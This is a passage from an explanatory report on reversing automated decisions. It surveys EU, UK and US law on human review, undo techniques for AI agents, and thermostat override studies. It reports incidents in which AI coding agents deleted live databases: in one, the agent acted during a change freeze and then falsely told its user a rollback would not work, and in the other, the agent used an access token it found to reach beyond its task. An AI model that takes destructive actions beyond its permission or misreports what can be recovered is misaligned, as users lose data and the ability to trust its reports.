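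National governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Workers in a country that has not done so generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, because an EU directive binds governments and not companies. A platform that operates across the EU therefore has to check each country's law, although it could also apply the directive's procedure everywhere.

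### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most solely automated decisions, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, still face restrictions close to the old ones.

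The new articles apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement." To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a company has to consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on draft guidance for applying the articles. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, draft of March 31, 2026) has separate chapters on when a decision is solely automated and on the safeguards a company must provide. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A company that relies on the draft should check for changes, especially to the test for meaningful involvement,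 because that test determines whether the articles apply.

### Colorado, California and federal credit law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Colorado's new rules apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027 and replace the state's 2024 AI law. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), in the version the state Senate amended on May 6, 2026, covers software that "materially influences" decisions about lending, housing, jobs, insurance and several other areas. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A decision can meet this test even if a person makes it.

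Someone who gets an adverse outcome can ask for meaningful human review. The bill defines this as review by a person who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who:

- considers relevant, available primary evidence;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

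For a credit refusal, primary evidence would presumably include the applicant's pay slips and bank statements, so a loan officer who looked only at the score would not meet the definition. A company can use its records to show that reviewers had training and access to the evidence. Showing that they do not default to the output is harder, because a reviewer who agrees with an accurate model will usually be right. The company could test for this by planting errors in the output and checking whether reviewers catch them. The definition doesn't include a minimum review time, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per case could hardly consider the evidence.

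The company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," which the bill does not define. In the earlier example with the poor appeals process, a $40 check was worthwhile only when the applicant's losses were counted, so the lender could argue that such a check is commercially unreasonable. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the review by January 1, 2027, and could settle the question in those rules.

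Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing action. An applicant who never gets a review can complain to the attorney general but gains no new right to sue.

From January 1, 2027, companies must comply with rules from California's privacy agency that apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a person in a significant decision. The rules don't apply if the company has a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, people can generally opt out of the automated decision.

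California does not require a company to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information that the person appealing submits. In effect, the company can choose whether to involve a human before the decision or after it. Many companies will probably prefer appeals, because an opt-out requires them to find another way to decide the case, while an appeal requires work only when someone objects.

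Federal law also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The law doesn't require anyone to reconsider the refusal, but an applicant who learns that the lender used the wrong income knows what to dispute.

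### The rules compared

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Reviewer's powers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | No such decision without an exception; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Change the decision | In force since May 25, 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Design for oversight; trained people assigned to it | Override or reverse the output; stop the system | December 2, 2027 for credit scoring |
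| EU Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or closure of a worker's account | A person decides; written reasons; review on request | Correct the decision | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Change the decision | In force since February 5, 2026 |
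| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Notice within 30 days; human review on request, if commercially reasonable | Approve, modify or override | January 1, 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | A significant decision in which software replaces a person | An opt-out or a human appeal | Overturn the decision | January 1, 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, however made | Specific reasons | No review required | In force since the 1970s |

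### One credit refusal under each law

Suppose a lender's model refuses a home loan and no loan officer looks at the application. The software has misread the applicant's $48,000 income as $4,800, and the seller of the house will wait 14 days.

In the EU, the lender needs one of the three exceptions and will probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract. If that argument fails, the refusal is unlawful, even if the applicant never complains. If it succeeds, the applicant can ask for human intervention and point out the mistake. The lender has a month to respond under the GDPR, or up to three in complicated cases.

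In the UK, the lender needs an exception only if the model uses sensitive data. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and provide a way to respond, reach a person and contest the refusal. After a refusal, the applicant's position is much the same as in the EU, but the lender has much less to justify beforehand.

A Colorado loan applicant refused after January 1, 2027 should receive the reasons that federal law requires and a description of the model's role in the decision. Colorado law lets the lender put both in one notice. The applicant can then have an incorrect income figure corrected and ask for human review. The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so an applicant whose data are accurate can challenge the model's output only through the review.

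In California, a loan applicant may get only the reasons for denial that federal law requires. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and this usually includes what someone writes on a personal loan application. The state's opt-out and human appeal are therefore more likely to help someone whose rental application a landlord's software has rejected.

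None of these laws guarantees the applicant a human review within 14 days. In Colorado, the notice alone can lawfully take 30 days, and the bill sets no deadline for the review that follows. The designer should therefore base deadlines on the reversal window and treat the legal deadlines as an outer limit.

If a loan officer seriously considers the application first and still misses the mistake, the lender's decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 and the new UK articles do not give the applicant a right to human intervention. In Colorado the applicant keeps the right to review, because the model still influenced the outcome.

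The EU has partly closed this gap for smaller loans. Under its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers can ask for human review whenever a lender used automated processing in assessing their creditworthiness. The directive does not cover mortgages.

### From prohibition to safeguards

The UK has moved from prohibiting most solely automated decisions to allowing them with safeguards, and the Commission's proposal would move the EU partway in that direction. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission wants to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive without weakening protection. Barczentewicz, whose think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, supports much of the reform, calls the point about contracts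 the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. If companies could automate only decisions that no person could make, the contract exception would hardly ever apply to lending, because loan officers made these decisions long before models existed.

Reviews on request also cost much less than checking every refusal. Suppose the lender from the earlier example refuses 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly, and each review costs $40. Checking every refusal costs $400,000 and prevents 200 of the mistakes, or $2,000 per mistake. If 500 people ask for a review and the lender finds 50 mistakes, it spends $20,000, or $400 per mistake.

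But this leaves 450 people wrongly refused, compared with 300 if a loan officer checks every case. As in the earlier calculation, the economic case for safeguards depends on how many wrongly refused people use them successfully.

Civil-society groups doubt that safeguards people must request are enough. The consumer organization BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* calls for allowing automated decisions only when they are necessary. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards and wants the EU to reject the whole package, even though the first compromise left the article unchanged. A prohibition also protects people who would not use a right to review because they do not know that a model refused them or lack the time to object.

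The two sides also disagree about who should settle unclear cases. EDRi would rather give regulators more support and clarify existing duties than amend the law. Barczentewicz thinks regulators' broad interpretations cause much of the problem, and objects that the May compromise would give them more say over Article 22. Companies have reason to want clearer rules, because a lender that misjudges what counts as "necessary" or "meaningful" may find out only after it has unlawfully refused thousands of people.

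## Building undo into the system

A right to have a decision reversed helps only if someone has built a way to reverse it. Most of the techniques come from databases and file storage. A designer can keep a copy of the old state, delay an action until someone has had time to object, or prepare a compensating action in case the old state is gone.

| Technique | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
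| Soft deletion | Bring back a deleted item until the system erases it | Restart work that stopped when the item disappeared |
| Version history | Bring back earlier versions of the files it tracks | Restore anything it does not track |
| Snapshot | Return a whole system to one moment | Keep the good changes people have made since then |
| Database transaction | Cancel a group of changes before the database makes them final | Cancel changes in other systems |
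| Delay | Stop an action completely if someone objects in time | Help if nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Payment hold | Release a customer's money before the shop collects it | Reverse a payment the shop has collected |
| Gradual release | Spare most users from a bad change | Help the users who got it first |
| Compensating action | Make good part of a loss | Restore the original state |

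### Keeping the old state

Soft deletion hides an item immediately but erases it only after a set time. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted computer vision projects for 30 days. Deleting a project also cancels any training job that is using it, so a user who restores the project may have to start the training again.

The undo window has to be longer than people take to notice the loss. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps deleted storage volumes (virtual disks) for 48 hours. If an agent deletes one at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, the window closed 14 hours earlier. Users also have to be able to find the undo option. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer complains that the dashboard does not show volumes detached from a service, so nobody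 can see or cancel their deletion there.

Programmers mostly use a program called Git to keep a history of successive versions of their files. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Git to undo an AI agent's changes to files, but points out that it tracks only the folder where someone set it up and can take a lot of space. Git also cannot restore changes that nobody has saved to the history. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code therefore looks at the state of the folder before it decides on a command that could discard such changes. Even the standard way of undoing a save can be incomplete. When Waghmare and Sufi tried it partway through merging two versions of a project, it restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

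A snapshot captures a whole system at one moment. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps for its customers, lets them return a live database to any second of the past seven days, or 28 days on some plans. Doing so removes everything newer from the live database, so a shop that goes back from Thursday to Monday loses three days of orders. It can then go back further but not forward again. Customers can preview the old data before restoring it, which reduces the risk of choosing the wrong moment.

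A database transaction groups several changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. The database can cancel the changes exactly until someone commits the transaction, which makes them final. Patil and colleagues let the user choose between leaving the transaction open until they have checked the result and committing at once with a reverse operation ready. Leaving it open guarantees an exact undo but may make other users wait. Committing at once avoids the wait, but the undo then depends on how well the reverse operation restores the earlier state.

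### Holding an action back

Delaying a message is often the only way to let people undo it. Gmail's "undo send" waits up to 30 seconds before sending an email, rather than recalling one already sent. Railway (2025) added a 48-hour delay before deleting whole projects after customers kept asking it to restore projects they had deleted by mistake, which it could only sometimes do.

With card payments, a shop can similarly ask the customer's bank to reserve the money and collect it later. If the shop cancels the order before collecting the money, it releases the reservation and the customer is not charged. The customer cannot spend the money while it is reserved, and the reservation expires, often after about a week.

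Software companies often release a change to a few users first. This helps most when evidence of a problem is slow to arrive. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a new model raises the share of mistakes from 5 to 10 percent. The lender needs the results of 500 of the new model's decisions to see the difference, and results take five days to come in. If the new model decides every application, the lender will notice after five and a half days and 275 extra mistakes. If it decides 2 percent of them, the lender will need 30 days but make only 30 extra mistakes. If results came in instantly, the lender would make 25 extra mistakes either way.

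### A changed order, a charge and an email

A customer who has ordered a blue chair for $90 writes to ask for "the green one." An AI agent takes this as a request for a second chair. It changes the order from one chair to two, charges the customer's card another $90, and emails a confirmation.

| Step | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order | Cancel the transaction before it commits; afterwards, change the order back | A second chair that the warehouse has already packed |
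| Charge the card | Release the money if the shop has only reserved it; otherwise, refund it | Several days without the money, and perhaps a fee for the shop |
| Send the email | Impossible; the shop can only send a correction | Whatever the customer did after reading it |

One database transaction cannot cover all three steps, because the bank and the email service have their own systems. The usual solution is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. Each step takes effect immediately, and the designer pairs it with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Here it would refund the card and then change the order back. The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the system removed the second chair first, the refund program might look up the price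 in the order and find nothing to refund.

The same method works for agents. *POLAR* discusses SagaLLM, a system in which a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the task. Recovery is therefore only as reliable as those actions.

The email should come last because the shop cannot take it back. If the bank declines 5 percent of these charges and the agent sends the email first, 50 of every 1,000 customers will receive confirmation of a change that never goes through. Putting the email last also leaves time for a check while the shop can still reverse everything. If a task has two irreversible steps, the one more likely to fail should usually come first, so that if it fails, the other has not happened yet.

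If the email fails, the system should try again instead of reversing the order and the charge. Retrying a charge is riskier because the bank may have taken the money even though its reply never arrived, so a second request could charge the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each charge a unique number, which lets the payment company recognize a repeated request. Compensating actions can also fail, for example when the customer has closed the card account, so the system should keep a list of unfinished ones and alert staff.

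Other people can also see a saga's unfinished work. Warehouse staff might pack two chairs before the bank declines the charge. The system can mark the order as "pending" until the last step so that they know to wait.

None of this catches the agent's mistake, because a saga recovers automatically only from failed steps. The order changes, the charge goes through and the email arrives, so no compensating action starts. Somebody has to detect the wrong decision, which here means the customer has to notice the second chair and write back.

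### Systems that give AI agents an undo

GoEx, a system by Patil and colleagues, was an early attempt at a general undo for agents. They argue that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so the agent should act first and the user should check afterwards. For each action, GoEx looks in a table for a matching reverse action. If it finds none, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. Under this design, the model may be wrong once about each kind of action, and even one error is too many if the action deletes the only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions.

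Even an obvious reverse action can be wrong. Deleting a Slack message seems to reverse sending one, but if the delete command takes a number of messages, the wrong number would delete other people's. For files and databases, GoEx can first try the action and its reverse on an isolated copy or a small test version. For actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, GoEx limits what the agent can access. For example, an agent sending a Slack message does not get the user's bank password. Patil and colleagues presented a design but did not measure how often the reversals worked.

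In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much undo helps a group of agents, also called STRATUS, that repair faults in cloud services without human involvement. The system rates the severity of a fault by counting alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. After each attempted repair, which can take up to 20 commands, it keeps the changes if the severity has not risen. Otherwise it reverses them one by one, starting with the latest. It moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and refuses any action it cannot undo.

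| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 14 minutes |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 20 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 | 1 minute |

Retrying without undo helped little because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems are too few to measure the benefit of undo precisely, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. On a second set of problems, STRATUS solved 9 of 18. In eight of the problems, however, it relied on simulated faults that went away when it restarted the affected program. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault.

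STRATUS guarantees that the service will be no worse after a repair than before it, but the service can get worse during the repair. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 30 before STRATUS brings it back to 15, and customers could notice this in the meantime. The guarantee depends on only one agent making changes at a time and on each undo being exact. The researchers acknowledge that exact undo is hard when a repair affects an application's own data or outside services.

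Newer systems try to cover an agent's whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes keeping a task's changes only if the task meets its required conditions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines in *Cordon*. It makes an agent's changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It checks everything together before releasing any of it, which in effect puts every irreversible step last.

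Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step does. For example, an agent may read an error log that contains a secret key, summarize the log, and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks normal, but together they may leak the key. In 45 test tasks that each involved breaking a rule, an unprotected agent completed every violation. Methods based on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. A misreading that breaks no rule, as with the second chair, could still get through. An outbox is also unsuitable for an action whose result the agent needs. For example, the agent cannot find out whether the bank will accept a charge before sending it.

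When a system undoes an agent's changes, it must also restore the agent's earlier memory of the task. Otherwise, the agent may continue as if those changes were still in place. According to *Revisable by Design*, restoring the memory is always possible, because the software can cut the agent's context back to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

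A general undo is still far off. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one task may change local files, a database and a web service, each of which keeps versions in its own way or not at all. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's changes must not remove another's. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with the task's changes, so that software can find those changes and reverse or compensate for each one.

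### Undoing a decision about a person months later

A person may learn of a mistake long after the decision. Suppose the applicant whose $48,000 income the lender's software misread as $4,800 finds out eight months after the refusal. To reverse more than its own record, the lender needs a log that contains:

- the data the model used, and where each item came from;
- the model's version, its score, the cutoff, and the name of anyone who approved the refusal;
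- everyone who received the data or the decision, with the date and the reference number in their system;
- later decisions that relied on the refusal;
- the training datasets that include the case, and the models the lender trained on them.

The lender has to record all of this when it acts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. It argues that a system cannot reverse an effect unless it recorded how to do so at the time.

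When the lender corrects its own record, copies held by other organizations do not change. If it sent an insurer the wrong income for an applicant, it has to send a correction and check that the insurer has applied it. In the EU, the GDPR requires an organization that corrects personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the insurer raised the applicant's premium because of the wrong figure, it has to reverse that decision separately.

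The mistake may also have become training data. Some lenders fill in the missing repayment records of refused applicants by assuming that they would have defaulted. The wrongful refusal enters the data as an example of a bad borrower, and the next model becomes slightly more likely to refuse similar people. Correcting the customer's file changes neither the dataset nor a model already trained on it. One wrong case will rarely matter, but if the software misread 2,000 forms, the lender should correct the data, retrain the model, and recheck the refusals that the affected model produced.

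Agents with long-term memory can repeat a mistake when they rely on a wrong memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's entire memory each time the agent adds something, so a user can ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier version. Going back also removes anything correct the agent has learned since. It does not reverse what the agent did in other systems while it relied on the wrong memory.

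The log also has to survive the failure it is needed to recover from. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reports a test of a program that kept its recovery records in the same running process as the agents. When the researchers introduced a fault, the program lost every session the fault affected. A log like the lender's should be on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Because the log holds personal data for months or years, the lender should also limit who can read it.

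### Two databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent acted during a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The app was a demo, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports.

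Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent testing a change could damage live data. After the incident, it began separating the live database from the one used for previews and testing. It also announced a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Today, rolling back a development version does not affect the live database, which has its own recovery tools.

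The other case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data on Railway. In April 2026, a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave it access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project.

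The request that deleted PocketOS's database also made its backups appear to be gone. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that founder Jeremy Crane said the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Early coverage described the data as lost, but Railway later recovered all of it. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters.

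Railway already had an undo for this mistake, but only in its dashboard. A customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a request from a program erased the volume at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way less than two weeks before the PocketOS deletion. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48 hours to requests from programs, as its post *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) describes. It also began to delay the deletion of backups.

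### Testing the undo before relying on it

Lemkin and Crane both believed for a time that their data were gone, although a copy existed. A restore drill, in which people make a deliberate mistake on a copy of the system and practice recovering from it, would probably have shown them what they could recover and how.

| Test | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Restore drill | A person who did not build the system can restore it from the written instructions |
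| Time to restore | Normal service returns before the reversal window closes |
| Coverage | Every type of action that could do serious harm has a tested undo or a compensating action |
| Protection of the backup | The agent cannot delete or change the backup with any access it can find |

The drill should follow the instructions rather than the agent's advice, since Replit's agent was wrong about its own platform. Someone should also make a legitimate change after the deliberate mistake, to see whether the restore erases that change. Afterwards, the tester should compare the restored contents with the original, because a message that the restore has finished does not prove that the data are complete.

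Even if 20 out of 20 restore drills succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16 percent. The restore success rate also limits d, the chance that someone notices a mistake and reverses it in time. If people notice 80 percent of mistakes early enough and the restore works 90 percent of the time, d is about 0.72.

Restore time is the time from the first report of the mistake until people can work normally again, including the time it takes to find someone with permission to start the restore. The tester should also measure how much recent work is missing afterward. With one backup a day, a restore can lose almost a full day of data even if it takes only five minutes.

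The share of actions that an undo covers can overstate how much of the possible harm it covers. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions and the undo covers 9,900 of them, or 99 percent. If a mistake would cost $2 in each of those actions and $1,000 in each of the other 100, the undo covers only about 17 percent of the possible harm. Saving a copy before each action is often not enough to make the remaining actions undoable. In recordings of agents at work, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 actions that added text to a file, but only 15 met their conditions for undoing the action with a private copy. In the simulation, the copies restored all 15 files exactly. Their rules also require the system to confirm that it has saved the copy before the agent acts.

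To test the backup's protection, someone signs in as the agent on a copy of the system and tries to delete the backup. They should try the dashboard, the command line and direct requests from a program, since Railway's undo originally covered only one of these. They should also search the computer for tokens and passwords, because the agent in the PocketOS case used one it had found there. If any attempt succeeds, the designer should move the backup to a separate account the agent cannot reach, with a delay before anyone can erase it. The designer should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, because each may offer another way to delete the data.

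## Letting users override a running system: the smart thermostat

Unlike a restored file, which stays restored, a thermostat keeps acting after someone changes it. If someone turns the heating up at 9 p.m., the schedule may turn it down again at 10. An override for a system like this has to change what the system is doing now and determine what it will do next.

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, define an intervention as a user diverting an automated system from its preset behavior while it is running. Interventions are unplanned exceptions and should take effect at once, whereas configuration changes what the system normally does. A thermostat that doesn't distinguish between the two may change its schedule when a user only wants one warm evening, or may make someone whose working hours have changed correct it every day.

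### Designing the override

People can only override a change they know about. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in 63 California homes where the company Olivine changed thermostat settings remotely. Researchers later interviewed nine participants. Those with one brand of thermostat had not seen the notices in its app or on the device, and those with the other brand had seen only the app notices. An app also reaches only the people who have it, which may exclude children and guests. The display on the wall should therefore show the current setting, what caused it and when it will end. Routine schedule changes don't need an alert.

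Overriding a change should take one step, such as turning the dial, with no password or menu. A button that restores the previous setting would also help, since people may not remember what it was. In the California trials, people who overrode a change tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond the previous setting, which such a button might prevent.

How long an override should hold depends on why someone made it:

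| The override ends | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time, such as two hours | A guest who is cold | The guest stays all evening |
| At the next scheduled change | A schedule that is usually right | The next change is ten minutes away |
| When the house is empty | A change made for comfort | The sensor misses someone who is asleep |
| When a person cancels it | An illness that lasts several days | Everyone forgets about it |

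Forgetting to end an override can be dangerous in other systems. Schmidt and Herrmann describe truck drivers who turn off automatic distance braking, forget to turn it back on, and cause accidents. A reasonable default for a thermostat is an override that lasts a few hours, with its end time on the display and a simple way to extend it.

The designer must also decide whether the system should learn from overrides. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied a Honeywell thermostat that offered to make an override permanent, but only if the new setting used less energy. This protects an efficient schedule, but a household that turns the heating up every evening has to keep doing so. Learning from every override would be worse, because one cold guest could change the schedule. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override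 behavior for demand response applications* finds that routine and a gradual build-up of discomfort both contribute to overrides. A thermostat could wait until someone has made a similar change at the same hour on several days, then suggest a new schedule that the user can accept or refuse.

The override has to work even when other parts of the system fail. Remote commands usually pass through the manufacturer's servers, and in the California trials, thermostats that didn't respond had generally lost Wi-Fi. The control on the wall should work without a connection. Each remote command should include its own end time, so a thermostat that goes offline at 3 p.m. still returns to normal at 5. If the software crashes, a simpler backup control should keep the house from freezing or overheating.

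### Overrides and the missing energy savings

An easy override can also make it easier to use energy. Brandon and colleagues recruited 1,385 California households at places such as malls and festivals in 2012 and early 2013, then randomly offered about half of them a free smart thermostat with professional installation. About 73 percent of the households offered a thermostat got one. The researchers compared the two groups' energy use over 18 months, adjusting for the households that were offered a thermostat but never got it.

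Engineering models had predicted that the thermostats would cut electricity use by 1.3 percent and natural gas use by 4 percent. Instead, the thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09 percent and increased gas use by 1.7 percent, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for gas runs from a saving of about 2 percent to an increase of about 6 percent, which rules out the predicted saving. For electricity, the margin is nearly 4 percentage points in either direction, so a saving of 1.3 percent remains possible.

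In logs from 372 homes, people scheduled cooling at 79°F and heating at 64°F on average, slightly more economical than the 78°F and 68°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But they overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter, which uses more energy.

Overrides probably explain part of the missing saving, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the saving was missing. The tenth of households that overrode most often used about 32 percent more gas than the control group, but people who like a warm house would override more and would also use more gas with any thermostat. If overrides were the whole explanation, households that overrode less than the median should have used less gas than the control group, but they did not use significantly less. Households that programmed more settings than the median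 did use about 8 percent less. Brandon and colleagues warn against treating any of these comparisons as causal.

These overrides also may not have been mistakes. Someone who pays a little more for a comfortable evening may have made a good choice, but the energy bill does not measure the comfort.

### How often people override a utility

The conflict is greater when a utility changes the setting. In a demand-response event, the utility raises the temperature on enrolled thermostats for a few hours on a hot afternoon, so that air conditioners use less power while the grid is short. If a resident overrides the setting during those hours, the utility loses much of the reduction it wanted from that home.

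Estimates of how often people override utilities' changes to their thermostats vary widely. Bourg and colleagues cite a rate of 14.8 percent in California in 2019 from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021). That study used data from 6,389 thermostats in North America. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users of ecobee thermostats overrode 35 percent of utilities' changes. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* estimated a rate of about 21 percent in simulated winter events, based on data from 701 homes in Quebec. Figures from utilities may be too low, because many utilities remove households that override often.

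The studies also looked at what makes people more likely to override:

- **Outdoor heat.** In Bourg and colleagues' trials, override rates stayed about the same as the temperature rose. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covered about 5,000 households, did find that indoor and outdoor temperatures mattered, as did the type of housing and the household's earlier overrides and events. A study of 63 homes could easily miss a moderate effect, so the larger one is the better guide.
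- **Size of the change.** *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* used data from 27,764 thermostats. People who moved the setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, and those who moved it by 8°F after about 15. This measures how far people moved the setting, not how far the utility had moved it, but it suggests that people who are very uncomfortable act quickly.
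- **Cooling the house beforehand.** Utilities often do this to keep people comfortable during the event. In the California trials, overrides rose slightly on days with precooling, and some participants said they noticed the heat more afterwards.
- **Notice.** In one trial, Olivine sent a new setting every hour, so participants got up to seven notices per event. No thermostat completed every change on any test day. Bourg and colleagues blame the repeated notices, although the changing temperatures may also have annoyed people.
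- **Payment.** Bourg and colleagues suggest that payments and emergency appeals may discourage overrides in utility programs, but they did not have the data to test this.

### The Texas complaints of June 2021

In mid-June 2021, the Texas grid operator asked residents to save power by setting their thermostats to 78°F. Some residents then found that someone else had already raised the setting. *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* (Mulder, 2021) recounts that a Houston family "woke up sweating." The family received the alert about the change only later, according to AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat up as power companies alter smart thermostats*. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that a Galveston woman looked into why her family's home had become so hot and found the explanation in an activity log.

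Both households were enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, a program run by EnergyHub. The program could raise the temperature by up to four degrees, two to ten times a summer, and gave participants a chance to win $5,000 toward their energy bills. The utility CenterPoint held one of its two yearly tests on June 16, from 2 to 5 p.m.

The television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that power companies had done this without permission. Mulder rated the claim false, because people had to accept the terms to enroll and could leave any event through the thermostat or its app. But someone who accepted terms in an app months earlier may not recognize an event when it happens, and an override is of little use to them if they think the air conditioner is broken. The Houston family's thermostat had come with a home security package, and it is unclear why they did not know about the program.

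Surprise can also reduce participation more than an override would, because a surprised household may leave the program, as the Galveston family did. If EnergyHub runs ten events a summer, a household that overrides one of them still takes part in the other nine. San Antonio's utility, CPS Energy, alerts people on their phones and thermostats before an event and announces it on social media and local news.

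### Why a little control may be enough

A utility could block overrides. One of the two thermostat brands in the California trials lets the operator do this, although Olivine never used the feature. Blocking overrides would make the savings more predictable, but a person who felt ill in the heat could not cool the room. People might also be less willing to enroll.

Experiments on forecasting support this last concern. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' ranks on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

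In a second experiment with 816 people, more of them chose the model when they could adjust it, but the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. The model was chosen by 47 percent of those who could not adjust it, 71 percent of those who could adjust it by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent of those who could adjust it by only 2. Those who could adjust it also made more accurate forecasts overall, because more of them relied on the model. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

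Later studies mostly support this result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people predict bicycle rentals. About 74 percent chose to use a model when they could adjust it slightly, compared with 51 percent when they could not change it. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect on their choice. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021) also confirmed the original result and found that letting people influence the algorithm's design helped less than letting them change its output. Cheng and Chouldechova's *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2023) confirmed the original result only in part.

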